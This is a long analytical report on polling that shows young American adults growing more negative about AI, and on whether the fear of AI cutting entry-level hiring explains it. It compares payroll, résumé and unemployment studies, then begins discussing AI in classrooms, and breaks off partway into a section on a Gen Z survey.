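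The fall Harvard Youth Poll covers only people aged 18 to 29, so it can't show whether older people feel differently. It surveyed 2,024 of them from September 30 to October 7, using a probability-based panel. *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that 64% called the replacement of jobs by AI a serious threat to their long-term financial security. *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) reports that more of them said the same of the cost of living (79%), large corporations (68%) and trade wars (68%).

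Fear of losing work to AI is also more common among young people in Europe. A European Commission survey of 18 countries in spring 2026 found it highest among younger, poorer and less educated people (Stan, 2026, *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*). This makes it less likely that young Americans' job fears have purely American causes. It doesn't establish that young Europeans think AI does more harm than good, since the age patterns for job fears and perceived harm have often differed in the United States.

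### What the polls agree on

Three pollsters asked young adults the same general question about AI in both 2025 and 2026. Negative answers rose by 11 points in the Bentley-Gallup survey, 13 in Quinnipiac's and 8 in Pew's. The Bentley-Gallup rise alone is of borderline statistical significance, but chance is unlikely to explain such large rises in three separate samples. Annenberg's 6-point fall during 2026 is weak evidence against a rise because it covers only a few months and about 200 young adults.

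Pew has also asked its question for long enough to compare the results with the Bentley-Gallup series. The table uses the same estimate for adults over 30 as before, and a positive gap again means young adults were more negative.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults more concerned than excited | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Gap with adults over 30 on concern (estimate) | −13 | −15 | −4 | +4 |
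| Young adults' harm share | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| Age gap in harm share (estimate) | −12 | −5 | +6 | +10 |

In both the Pew and Bentley-Gallup surveys, young adults were at first much less likely than older adults to view AI negatively, but they have since caught up with or passed them. Between 2024 and 2026, the gap shifted by 19 points in Pew's surveys and 15 in Bentley-Gallup's. Pew's estimates for 2025 still had young adults slightly below older adults, which is consistent with the two groups being about level that year.

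The change among young adults is even larger over Pew's full series. In 2021, 31% of them were more concerned than excited, though Roser notes that Pew worded the question a little differently that year. Concern among people over 30 rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, while concern among young adults kept rising after 2023.

The polls differ on whether older adults became more negative about AI in the past year. The share of them who said AI does more harm than good rose by about 7 points in the Bentley-Gallup survey and about 10 in Quinnipiac's, but Pew found almost no change in their concern about AI, and a 5-point fall among people aged 50 to 64. The 2026 rise in negative views may therefore be less general than the Bentley-Gallup figures suggest.

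In each of these probability-based polls, negative answers to the general questions now outnumber positive ones in every age group. Young adults used to be the main exception. As recently as April 2025, more of Quinnipiac's Gen Z respondents expected AI to do good in their daily lives than expected it to do harm. The polls provide stronger evidence that young adults have lost that optimism than that they are now the most negative age group.

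## Fear for entry-level work as an explanation

The most common explanation for young adults' answers is that they fear AI is removing entry-level jobs, which require little or no experience and are where most people start their careers. On this account, young people expect to lose out because they are the ones looking for these jobs, so they judge that AI does more harm than good. A 50-year-old may expect AI to destroy just as many jobs but doesn't have to find a first one, which would explain why the young are more negative.

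### Who makes the argument

In Bentley's summary of the 2026 results, Marco Marabelli, a professor of computer information systems at the university, attributes young Americans' negative views of AI partly to fear about work. He says people in college or early in their careers "are afraid their future relies on how much companies will use AI" in place of human workers. He also says that young people care more than older people about the environment, and that AI's data centers need a lot of electricity and water.

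Zach Hrynowski, an education researcher at Gallup, thinks worse prospects for entry-level workers may be driving Gen Z's anger about AI, according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). His evidence comes from a Gallup survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, run from February 24 to March 4, 2026. In the survey, 31% said AI made them angry, up from 22% a year earlier (Walton Family Foundation, GSV Ventures and Gallup, *The AI Paradox*, 2026). Hrynowski observes that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest, and contrasts them with people in mid-career who try out AI without feeling as threatened by it.

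Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a longer version of this explanation. In it, Hrynowski imagines a student who has paid for four years of college and now sees AI upending the industry. He calls this "one of my working theories" and suspects that what young people have learned about the harms of social media also plays a part. The survey didn't establish the link to jobs, which is a guess by someone who knows the data.

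The age pattern in anger may have other explanations. The oldest members of Gen Z turn 29 in 2026, and many of them have worked for years, but Hrynowski's theory is about high school seniors and college students. If fear of not finding a first job were the main cause, one might expect anger to peak in the early twenties. The adults in the survey were also less likely than the schoolchildren to use AI every week (48% versus 56%), and people who never used it were far angrier than daily users.

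Anxiety about AI was 42% in 2026, about the same as the year before. If young people had grown more afraid for their futures, they should presumably have become more anxious. Hrynowski's theory could still be right if they were already anxious in 2025 and became angry once they decided that the damage was under way.

An April article in Fortune (2026) describes a "quiet erasure", in which companies that adopt AI keep their existing staff but stop filling junior positions, so young people could lose out without mass layoffs. People can fear this whether or not AI has in fact reduced hiring. Poll questions about losing a job may miss this fear, because it concerns never being hired.

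### Warnings and boos

Young people have heard such predictions from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Students about to apply for office jobs had good reason to see this as a threat to their own prospects. Young people may also hear about job losses to AI from one another. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 27% of 18-to-34-year-olds told a pollster that they or someone they know had lost a job to AI, though they could be wrong about the cause.

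Axios published the Amodei interview on May 28, 2025, about two weeks after the 2025 Bentley-Gallup survey ended. Young adults were already the most negative age group in that survey. The warning may have contributed to the 2026 rise, but it can't have started the change. Not all experts agreed with Amodei, and Pew Research Center notes that some have argued AI creates jobs.

In spring 2026, graduates booed several commencement speakers who talked about AI. CBS News' *Why are more young people angry about AI?* (2026) describes two cases. At the University of Central Florida, the real estate executive Gloria Caulfield presented AI as the next Industrial Revolution and seemed stunned by the loud booing. At the University of Arizona, graduates booed Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who told them, "There is a fear in your generation."

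The boos show that some graduates felt strongly enough to interrupt a ceremony, but not how many felt that way or why. Schmidt attributed the reaction to fear, but two students CBS News interviewed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave other reasons for disliking AI. One, days from graduating, worried that younger people would never learn to think for themselves. The other objected to companies pushing AI on consumers with little oversight. A third was hopeful because of AI's uses in medicine.

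### Do job forecasts explain the harm share?

In 2026, the share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose 13 points, and the share who said AI does more harm than good rose 11 points. The two views were also linked at the individual level in 2024, when 88% of people who saw more harm than good in AI expected job losses, compared with 59% of those who saw more good.

The 2024 figures also allow an estimate of how much the rise in expected job losses could have contributed to the rise in "more harm" answers. That year, 31% of all adults said "more harm", and 88% of them expected job losses, so about 27% of all adults gave both answers. Since 75% of all adults expected job losses, the share of that group who said "more harm" was about 36% (27 / 75). Among the other 25%, it was about 15%.

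The harm share was thus about 21 points higher among people who expected job losses. If that expectation caused the whole difference, and the same relationship held for young adults in 2026, a 13-point rise in the share expecting job losses would raise the harm share by 0.13 × 21, or a little under 3 points, but it actually rose by 11.

This estimate could be too high, because some people probably came to expect job losses as a result of disliking AI. It could also be too low, because someone who expected job losses in both years may have seen them as distant in 2025 and immediate in 2026, and the question would not record that change. But growth in the number of people who expect job losses can probably explain only about a quarter of the rise in the harm share.

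Expectations about jobs explain the age gap even less well. In 2025, young adults were about 14 points less likely than adults over 30 to expect job losses, and they were the most hopeful age group about job creation. By the same arithmetic, their harm share should have been about 3 points lower than older adults', but it was about 6 points higher. In 2026, people aged 45 to 59 were still more pessimistic about jobs than young adults but less negative on the harm question.

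Pew's surveys contain a similar mismatch, along with some evidence for a link. In June 2026, people 65 and over were the least likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but the most likely to be more concerned than excited about it. The changes since 2024 fit together much better:

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 | Change in points | More concerned than excited, 2024 | 2026 | Change in points |
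|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 | 39% | 55% | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 | 47% | 51% | +4 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 | 56% | 47% | −9 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 | 59% | 59% | 0 |

The more an age group's job expectations worsened, the more its concern rose. Four groups would fall into matching order by chance about once in 24 times, so this is only modest evidence. The same pattern would also appear if young adults had turned against AI for some other reason and then become more pessimistic about everything connected with it. Still, it suggests that job expectations may better explain why young adults changed their minds than why they differ from older people at any one time.

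### A forecast for the country and a threat to oneself

Defenders of the job explanation can reply that these questions measure the wrong thing, because Bentley-Gallup and Pew ask about the total number of US jobs ten or twenty years from now, not about who will lose work. A young adult could expect AI to create as many jobs as it destroys and still believe the new ones will go to people with experience, while a 55-year-old could expect heavy losses but plan to retire before they happen.

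People answer questions about the job market differently from questions about their own jobs. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete (up from 21% in April 2025). Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, concluded that people are more likely to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it.

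If the reply is right, young adults should stand out when pollsters ask about their own work. Gallup has long asked workers a similar question, whether they worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete in the near future. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported on September 15 that 27% did, up 7 points in a year. Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026) gives the 2026 figures by age, and Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026) gives the changes among younger workers since 2017 and 2025.

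| Workers who worry that technology will make their job obsolete | 2017 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 13% | 20% | 27% |
| Aged 18 to 44 | 10% | 26% | 34% |
| Aged 45 and over | 16% (estimate) | 13% (estimate) | 19% |

The estimates assume that 53% of workers are under 45, the share that the three 2026 figures imply. They suggest that younger workers were somewhat less worried than older ones in 2017 and are now much more worried. Young adults' views on whether AI does more harm than good reversed similarly, so these estimates support the job explanation better than the national forecasts do.

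The 2026 figures come from a small sample. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone from August 3 to 24, and only 507 of them had jobs. If half of those were under 45, the margin of sampling error would be about ±11 points for both the difference between the age groups and the change among younger workers since 2025. The 15-point age difference is therefore probably real. The 8-point rise in a year could be due to chance, but the rise since 2017 is too large for that.

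An age group of 18 to 44 is also too wide for the purpose, because it combines people in their first jobs with people who have worked for twenty years. In the Quinnipiac and Annenberg polls, which used narrower groups, the next age group up was more worried than young adults about losing its own work to AI. That doesn't fit Hrynowski's view that mid-career workers feel little threat. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June 2026, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and Konduparty (2026) reports that people of all ages broadly shared this fear. However, that 53% would include parents who worry about their children's jobs.

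The timing of the obsolescence worry also fits this explanation poorly. In August 2023, nearly three in ten workers aged 18 to 34 worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up from 17% in 2021, according to HR Dive. Gallup found that the gap between younger and older workers had widened over those two years. Yet in the Bentley-Gallup surveys of May 2023 and May 2024, young adults were less likely than older adults to say AI did more harm than good. So for about nine months, many young workers feared for their jobs without their age group turning against AI. The Gallup question is about technology in general, but ChatGPT came out between the 2021 and 2023 polls, so many respondents in 2023 were probably thinking of AI.

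People can also worry about losing a job to AI without expecting it to happen. In most waves of a separate Gallup study between 2023 and early 2026, only about 3% to 4% of workers thought it very likely that new technology, automation or AI would eliminate their job within five years.

The trend in worry about obsolescence partly fits the fear of losing white-collar work. Between 2021 and 2023, the share of workers worried about their jobs becoming obsolete rose from 8% to 20% among those with a college degree and hardly changed among those without one. Astro Awani reports that by 2026 it had reached 29% among graduates and 25% among other workers.

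### Finding a first job

Gallup's obsolescence question leaves out students and unemployed people, who have the most reason to fear that companies will stop hiring beginners. But in a spring 2026 Gallup study cited by Route Fifty, 42% of bachelor's degree students said they had reconsidered their major because of AI. Some may have been looking for a way to profit from AI, but the figure shows that many students think about it when they plan their careers. In the Harvard Youth Poll of November 2025, young adults were about three times as likely to expect AI to take opportunities away from them as to create more.

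Young people who already work have also become more negative about AI's effect on work. In *The AI Paradox*, 48% of employed Gen Z respondents said the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, up from 37% in 2025. In the Bentley-Gallup survey two months later, the share of young adults who said AI does more harm than good had also risen 11 points. *The AI Paradox* included no older respondents for comparison, and "risks in the workforce" could mean bad work and constant monitoring as well as lost jobs.

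The age gap is larger when pollsters ask about finding a job without mentioning AI. In a Gallup poll covered in Entrepreneur's *Young Americans Think It's a Terrible Time to Find a Job*, 43% of Americans aged 15 to 34 said it was a good time to find a job, compared with 64% of those 55 and over. This was the largest gap between young and old among the 141 countries surveyed. Confidence fell 27 points among the younger group between 2023 and 2025 but hardly changed among older people. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the worry had risen sharply among adults in general.

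The timing of the fall in job confidence fits the Bentley-Gallup results well. Fortune (2026) reported in May that another Gallup survey had found pessimism about job prospects emerging at the end of 2024 and continuing into 2025. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the share of young adults who said AI does more harm than good overtook the share of older adults who said so. Confidence in finding work is the only measure of job fear that fell mainly among the young and did so when this age gap opened.

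But young people can lose confidence in the job market without blaming AI. In May 2025, when that confidence had already collapsed, young adults were still more likely than any other age group to think AI would add jobs. That hope faded only over the following year. Young adults may have found work hard to get before they came to see AI as the reason. If so, fear for entry-level work could plausibly explain part of the 2026 rise, but most of the 9-point rise the year before would remain unexplained.

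## Whether AI has reduced hiring of young workers

Recent graduates were finding it harder to get work in May 2026 than before the pandemic, so young adults' fears about jobs had some basis. It is less clear that AI was the cause. Payroll records and online résumés show that employers have hired fewer beginners for the kinds of work AI can do, but economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI, and national unemployment surveys show little sign of it.

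### Unemployment among recent graduates

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has data going back to 1990 on recent graduates (people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree). Its unemployment rate covers those who have no job and are looking for one. Its underemployment rate is the share working in jobs that typically don't require a degree.

| Recent graduates | Unemployment | Underemployment |
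|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 5.7% | 42.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.7% | 41.5% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 5.2% | 42.5% |

The middle row comes from Quartz (2026), and the latest figures come from FingerLakes1.com's *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). Unemployment in the third quarter was the lowest in more than a year, but it was still well above the 3.6% of March 2019. The Bentley-Gallup interviews took place in May, before this improvement.

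Underemployment reached its highest level since 2020 at the end of 2025, although the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, notes in *Class of 2026* that it had risen only slightly over three years. The New York Fed cautions that some jobs counted as underemployment are skilled and well paid.

Graduates' prospects began to worsen long before AI could have had any effect. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, reports that recent graduates had lower unemployment than workers in general until early 2019 and have had higher unemployment since. By June 2026 the difference was the widest on record. Graduates still do better than young people without a degree, but this advantage has been shrinking since 2008, except briefly during the pandemic, according to Cleveland Fed research reported by HR Dive.

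AI can't have started these trends, though it may have added to them since 2023. The unemployment rate is a poor measure of AI's effect because it combines nursing graduates with computer science graduates and counts a programmer who settles for a retail job as employed. To isolate it, researchers need data on people's occupations and employers.

### The Stanford study of payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford study using records from ADP, which runs payroll for companies with more than 26 million US workers. The study's August 2026 revision covers a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

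The researchers first rank occupations by exposure to AI. They use ratings produced with OpenAI's GPT-4, which estimate how much a language model could take over or speed up each occupation's tasks. They then divide the occupations into five groups, or quintiles. Software developers are in the most exposed quintile, and many manual, cleaning and healthcare jobs are in the least exposed.

Next, they count the workers of each age in each quintile and compare the numbers with those from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. By June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and risen about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the rest, but there were only 89. That is 19% fewer than 110, which is the shortfall the researchers report. About half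 of the shortfall comes from growth in other jobs, so it doesn't mean that employment in exposed jobs fell 19%.

Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%. If demand for software or customer service had simply collapsed, employment would have fallen among experienced staff too.

The shortfall arose because firms hired fewer newcomers. After 2022, young workers in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, and the decline was at least as large as in the least exposed jobs. Layoffs would have produced the opposite pattern.

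Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on whether people hand tasks over to its Claude models or use them as an aid. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, and this relationship was steadily weaker for older workers. The researchers found no such decline where people mostly use AI as an aid. They regard this as their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs, since a general slump in office work wouldn't obviously affect the two groups of occupations differently.

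These losses do not amount to mass unemployment. Employment at these firms rose about 6% overall, and about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of jobs. Among 22-to-25-year-olds it fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses. Updated figures in Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* are similar. In July 2026, youth employment was down 1.3% from a year earlier, and employment in highly exposed occupations was up 0.1%.

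### How far the payroll results can be trusted

A company in trouble may stop hiring juniors for reasons unrelated to AI, and companies with many jobs exposed to AI may have had more trouble than others. The Stanford researchers therefore also compare more and less exposed jobs within the same company in the same month, separately for each age group. This removes the influence of anything that affects all of a company's jobs equally.

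Earlier versions of the paper led with these within-firm estimates, which showed a relative decline of 13% in data through July 2025 and 16% in data through September. In the 2026 revision, the within-firm estimates still point to a decline for young workers, but they are less secure. Their precision depends on which firms the researchers include, and the results are sensitive to how they process the data. The paper now leads with a simpler, less demanding comparison that does not adjust for how individual firms were doing. It shows a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025.

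The ADP firms are also larger than the average American firm and have more workers in exposed occupations. The researchers compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. In the ADP data, young workers' employment grew 13 points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. In the national survey, the difference was only 2 points, which could be due to chance.

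The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the differences were 23 and 21 points. They disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey may explain some of the disagreement, but young people may also have found AI-exposed jobs at firms outside the ADP sample. The payroll evidence is therefore much stronger for office work than for youth employment in general.

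### The Harvard study of firms that adopted AI

The Stanford data don't show which firms use AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) addresses this by comparing firms that have adopted it with firms that haven't. The 2025 version covered nearly 62 million workers and estimated that junior employment fell by nearly 8%. The May 2026 version uses LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements to cover about 65 million workers at 281,111 firms, and estimates a fall of about 9%.

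The two Harvard economists identified adopters of generative AI from their job postings. They searched 199 million postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" and found about 603,000 matches. They used a language model to pick out the roughly 132,000 that sought someone to build generative AI into the firm's own work. They counted any firm with at least one such posting as an adopter. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters. These were only 3.7% of firms, but they were large and accounted for about 16% of jobs in the data.

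The researchers measure seniority using a data company's classification, which is based on a person's job title, work history and age. They count the two lowest of its seven levels as junior.

They then use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in junior employment at adopters with the change at other firms. The two groups' trends were nearly parallel from 2015 to 2022. Junior employment at adopters began to fall behind in the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than if it had kept following the trend at other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters than at other firms for years, and it continued to do so.

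A stricter version, which compares juniors with seniors in the same firm and allows for industry-wide trends affecting juniors, also shows a decline of about 9%. Among juniors at adopting firms, employment fell about 7% in highly exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, but not for senior ones.

As in the Stanford study, the decline came from reduced hiring. After 2022, adopters hired about 4 fewer juniors per quarter than expected from the comparison, while junior departures fell by about 1. The paper describes the drop in hiring as about 80% of the earlier average, but that average appears to cover all firms, most of them small. The typical adopter hired around 15 juniors per quarter, so its reduction was probably closer to 25%.

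### The early start of the decline

The timing is a weak point. Junior employment at adopters began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, when few companies had reorganized any work around it. According to the paper's monthly figures, only about 500 of the 10,433 firms it counts as adopters had posted an AI job of this kind by the end of 2022, so most had not yet adopted AI by the paper's own measure when the decline began.

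Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms left junior posts empty because they expected AI to do the work soon. That is plausible, since not hiring someone is cheaper than laying them off later, and executives' mentions of AI on calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and mid-2023. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't test the idea. If it is right, some of the lost hiring reflects managers' expectations of AI and could return if those expectations prove too optimistic.

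A second test lines firms up by the date of their first AI job posting. Junior employment shows no unusual movement in the two years before that date, starts to fall about six months after it, and is 8% lower after two years. A single shock in early 2023 is therefore a less likely explanation. But firms may have advertised for AI specialists as part of a wider reorganization that would have reduced junior hiring anyway.

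The study also can't show how many junior jobs the whole economy has lost. Adopters employ roughly an eighth of the juniors in the data, so a 9% decline in junior jobs at those firms would remove only about 1% of all junior jobs, and other firms may have hired some of the people adopters turned away. But the method misses firms whose staff use AI without the firm having recruited specifically for it. If those firms also cut junior hiring, the comparison understates AI's effect.

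### Studies that find little or no effect

The most direct challenge to the claim that AI has reduced hiring of young workers comes from government unemployment data. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined data from June through August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. They reasoned that 2026 might be the first year workplaces used AI widely enough for an effect to show.

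The analysis found that unemployment among young graduates was not unusually high in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, and had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

This is a good test of whether graduates as a whole have suffered a shock that the comparison groups have not, but a weaker test of what the Stanford researchers describe, which is a loss of certain jobs partly offset by growth in others. The data come from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, which includes few people in any one age group and occupation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with the same survey, the results were too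 noisy to be of much use.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, looks for disruption across the whole labor market by comparing how quickly the mix of occupations is changing with the pace in earlier periods. It found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and a pace of change similar to that of the early personal computer and internet eras, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* adds that the mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the acceleration began before AI was common at work. An update on October 14, 2026, again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

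This work is good evidence against general job losses, but the Stanford researchers found no such losses either. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large change in their jobs would hardly show up in a measure covering everyone. Consistent with both sets of findings, the Dallas Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) found that employment had fallen more in exposed occupations, but only among younger workers, with at most a slight effect on overall unemployment.

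Evidence from Denmark is harder to compare because it comes from people who had jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, at 7,000 workplaces, and matched their answers to government records. According to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, AI adoption had almost no effect on these workers' earnings or hours. The results are weaker evidence about people whom employers never hired.

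### Other explanations for weak junior hiring

AI-exposed jobs tend to be office jobs for graduates, and many can be done from home. Several changes besides AI have affected such jobs since 2020. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test some of these as alternative explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in the relevant respect. The table shows how much less young workers' employment grew in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed from November 2022 to June 2026. The 95% margins of error are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

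| What the comparison allows for | Difference in points | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | ±10 |
| All three | −8 | ±11 |

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates discourage hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and adjusting for this sensitivity doesn't change the results. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted AI hadn't cut junior jobs more than other firms after earlier surprise rate increases,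 but those increases were much smaller than the ones in 2022 and 2023.

Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and then cut back, which could look like an effect of AI. But excluding computer occupations barely changes the Stanford results, and excluding technology firms shrinks them only slightly. The broader pandemic boom matters more. Relative to the least exposed occupations, youth employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. About 13 of those 30 points reversed the boom. That reversal was complete by about November 2022, so it can't explain the decline since then unless the correction went much too far.

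CBS News reports that average unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025. According to The Daily Upside, researchers at the New York Fed attribute 64% of this increase to remote work and note that the increase began before generative AI spread. New employees learn partly by sitting near experienced ones, so managers may avoid hiring beginners for teams that work from home.

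That leaves about 0.2 points of unemployment for everything else, including AI. But the later period starts before ChatGPT's release and ends before 2026, so an effect that grew in 2025 and 2026 would have little weight in the average. In the ADP data, young people's employment also fell in AI-exposed occupations that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work accounts for only about 3 of the 18 points.

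The question remains open, because other economists, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI and reduced hiring of young workers. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in summer 2026 was related to how easily people could do an occupation remotely. Remote work and AI may also act together, since firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

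Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves the Stanford estimate, and what remains could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt educated young workers, such as the disruption of school and college during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and courses, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data can't be used to tell which is right, because hardly any occupations have both low exposure to AI and many graduates. But among occupations where few workers have degrees, youth employment also fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, so worse-prepared graduates can't be the whole explanation.

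Employers have been hiring and laying off fewer people across the economy, which hurts newcomers, who have no job to keep. EPI considers the hiring slowdown the main reason for young graduates' difficulties. It finds that hiring is weak in all industries, including those that employ few graduates. It also notes that the information sector, which is thought to be highly exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

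A general hiring freeze could also make AI look responsible for job losses it didn't cause. Many jobs exposed to AI require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, and a freeze would quickly reduce the number of 22-to-25-year-olds in them. Less exposed jobs hire more people at 18, who would still be there at 22. But the Stanford researchers found a similar gap between more and less exposed jobs among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where the difference in entry age matters less. A general slowdown may well explain most of the rise in graduate unemployment, but it doesn't easily explain why the losses were so much greater in exposed jobs.

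### Fewer exposed jobs without a jump in unemployment

By late 2026, several independent sources showed weaker youth employment in occupations exposed to AI. Researchers disagreed mostly about the cause and the size of the effect, and few on either side believed that AI had caused large job losses overall. Headlines made the disagreement look wider. In August, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (Gaines, 2026) contrasted graduates who blamed AI with economists who weren't sure.

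Unemployment can stay fairly stable despite a shortage of certain entry-level jobs if young people take other work. The Stanford figures are consistent with this. The decline in AI-exposed jobs alone would have cut employment among 22-to-25-year-olds by about 6%, but their employment fell by about 2%. Payroll totals can't show whether the same people moved from exposed jobs to other work.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, comes closer to answering that question by looking at what students had studied. It reports that among new graduates with the greatest exposure to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. If those graduates were a fifth of their class, employment for the whole class would fall by only 1 point, a drop that a monthly survey could easily miss.

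Human resources executives say that AI's effects are clearer in merged roles and unfilled vacancies than in layoffs, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. SIEPR concludes that the tough job market for young workers may be partly due to AI. On November 23, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) similarly suggested that AI might be slowing hiring without raising unemployment.

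AI has probably reduced hiring for some entry-level office jobs, most clearly in professional, information and financial services. The evidence doesn't support a precise figure, and it gives no good reason to think that AI is the main cause of graduate unemployment. The timing also doesn't match the change in young adults' opinions very well, since hiring in jobs exposed to AI weakened from early 2023, about two years before young adults became more likely than older adults to call AI harmful.

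## Classrooms and the fear of thinking less

Another common explanation for young adults' negative answers is their experience of AI at school or college, where many encountered it before they did at work. On this account, students saw classmates cheat with chatbots, worked under rules that varied from class to class, and came to fear that relying on AI was weakening their own minds. They then judged AI as a whole by its effect on learning. Most people over 30 finished their education before ChatGPT appeared, so fewer of them would have formed an opinion this way.

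### Cheating and uneven rules

Many students believe that cheating with AI is common. In a Pew survey, nearly 60% of teenagers said students at their school use chatbots to cheat very or somewhat often (Small, 2026, *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now ‘Normal’*). In Gallup's 2026 study of Gen Z, 41% of school pupils said all or most of their classmates use AI when they aren't supposed to (Walsh, 2026, *Frustration, Skepticism*). Gallup asked about classmates because pupils may not admit to breaking rules, so the answers reflect suspicion as well as knowledge.

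Students who write their own essays may resent competing for grades with students who don't. But these figures don't show whether cheating turned students against AI, and students who cheat with AI presumably find it useful.

Surveys also conflict on how common school AI rules are. In the Gen Z study, 74% of pupils said their school had rules on AI. In a December 2025 RAND survey, only about a third of middle and high school students reported a schoolwide rule, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. A rule that applies in one teacher's class might count in the first survey but not in the second.

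The surveys differ even more on whether schools allow AI. In the Gen Z study, 65% of pupils whose school had a policy said they could use AI for schoolwork, including those who said it depended on the assignment or the teacher. In RAND's survey, fewer than one in ten said their school permits AI for homework. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that teenagers rarely receive guidelines on using it safely.

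Better guidance may help. Zach Hrynowski, the Gallup researcher who linked young people's anger to job prospects, told Walsh that students become a little less anxious and angry when a trusted adult shows them a good way to learn with AI. But a lack of rules can't easily explain why opinion worsened, because the share of pupils at schools with AI rules rose from 51% to 74% in the same year that Gen Z as a whole grew angrier.

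### What the Gen Z study found

The study by the Walton Family Foundation, GSV Ventures and Gallup is the most detailed recent survey of young people's views on AI. In early 2026, Gallup surveyed 877 of its panel members aged 18 to 29 and another 695 people aged 14 to 18, whom it reached through parents on the panel. The whole sample had a margin of sampling error of ±3.6 points. The Bentley-Gallup survey draws on the same panel, so the two surveys aren't fully independent.

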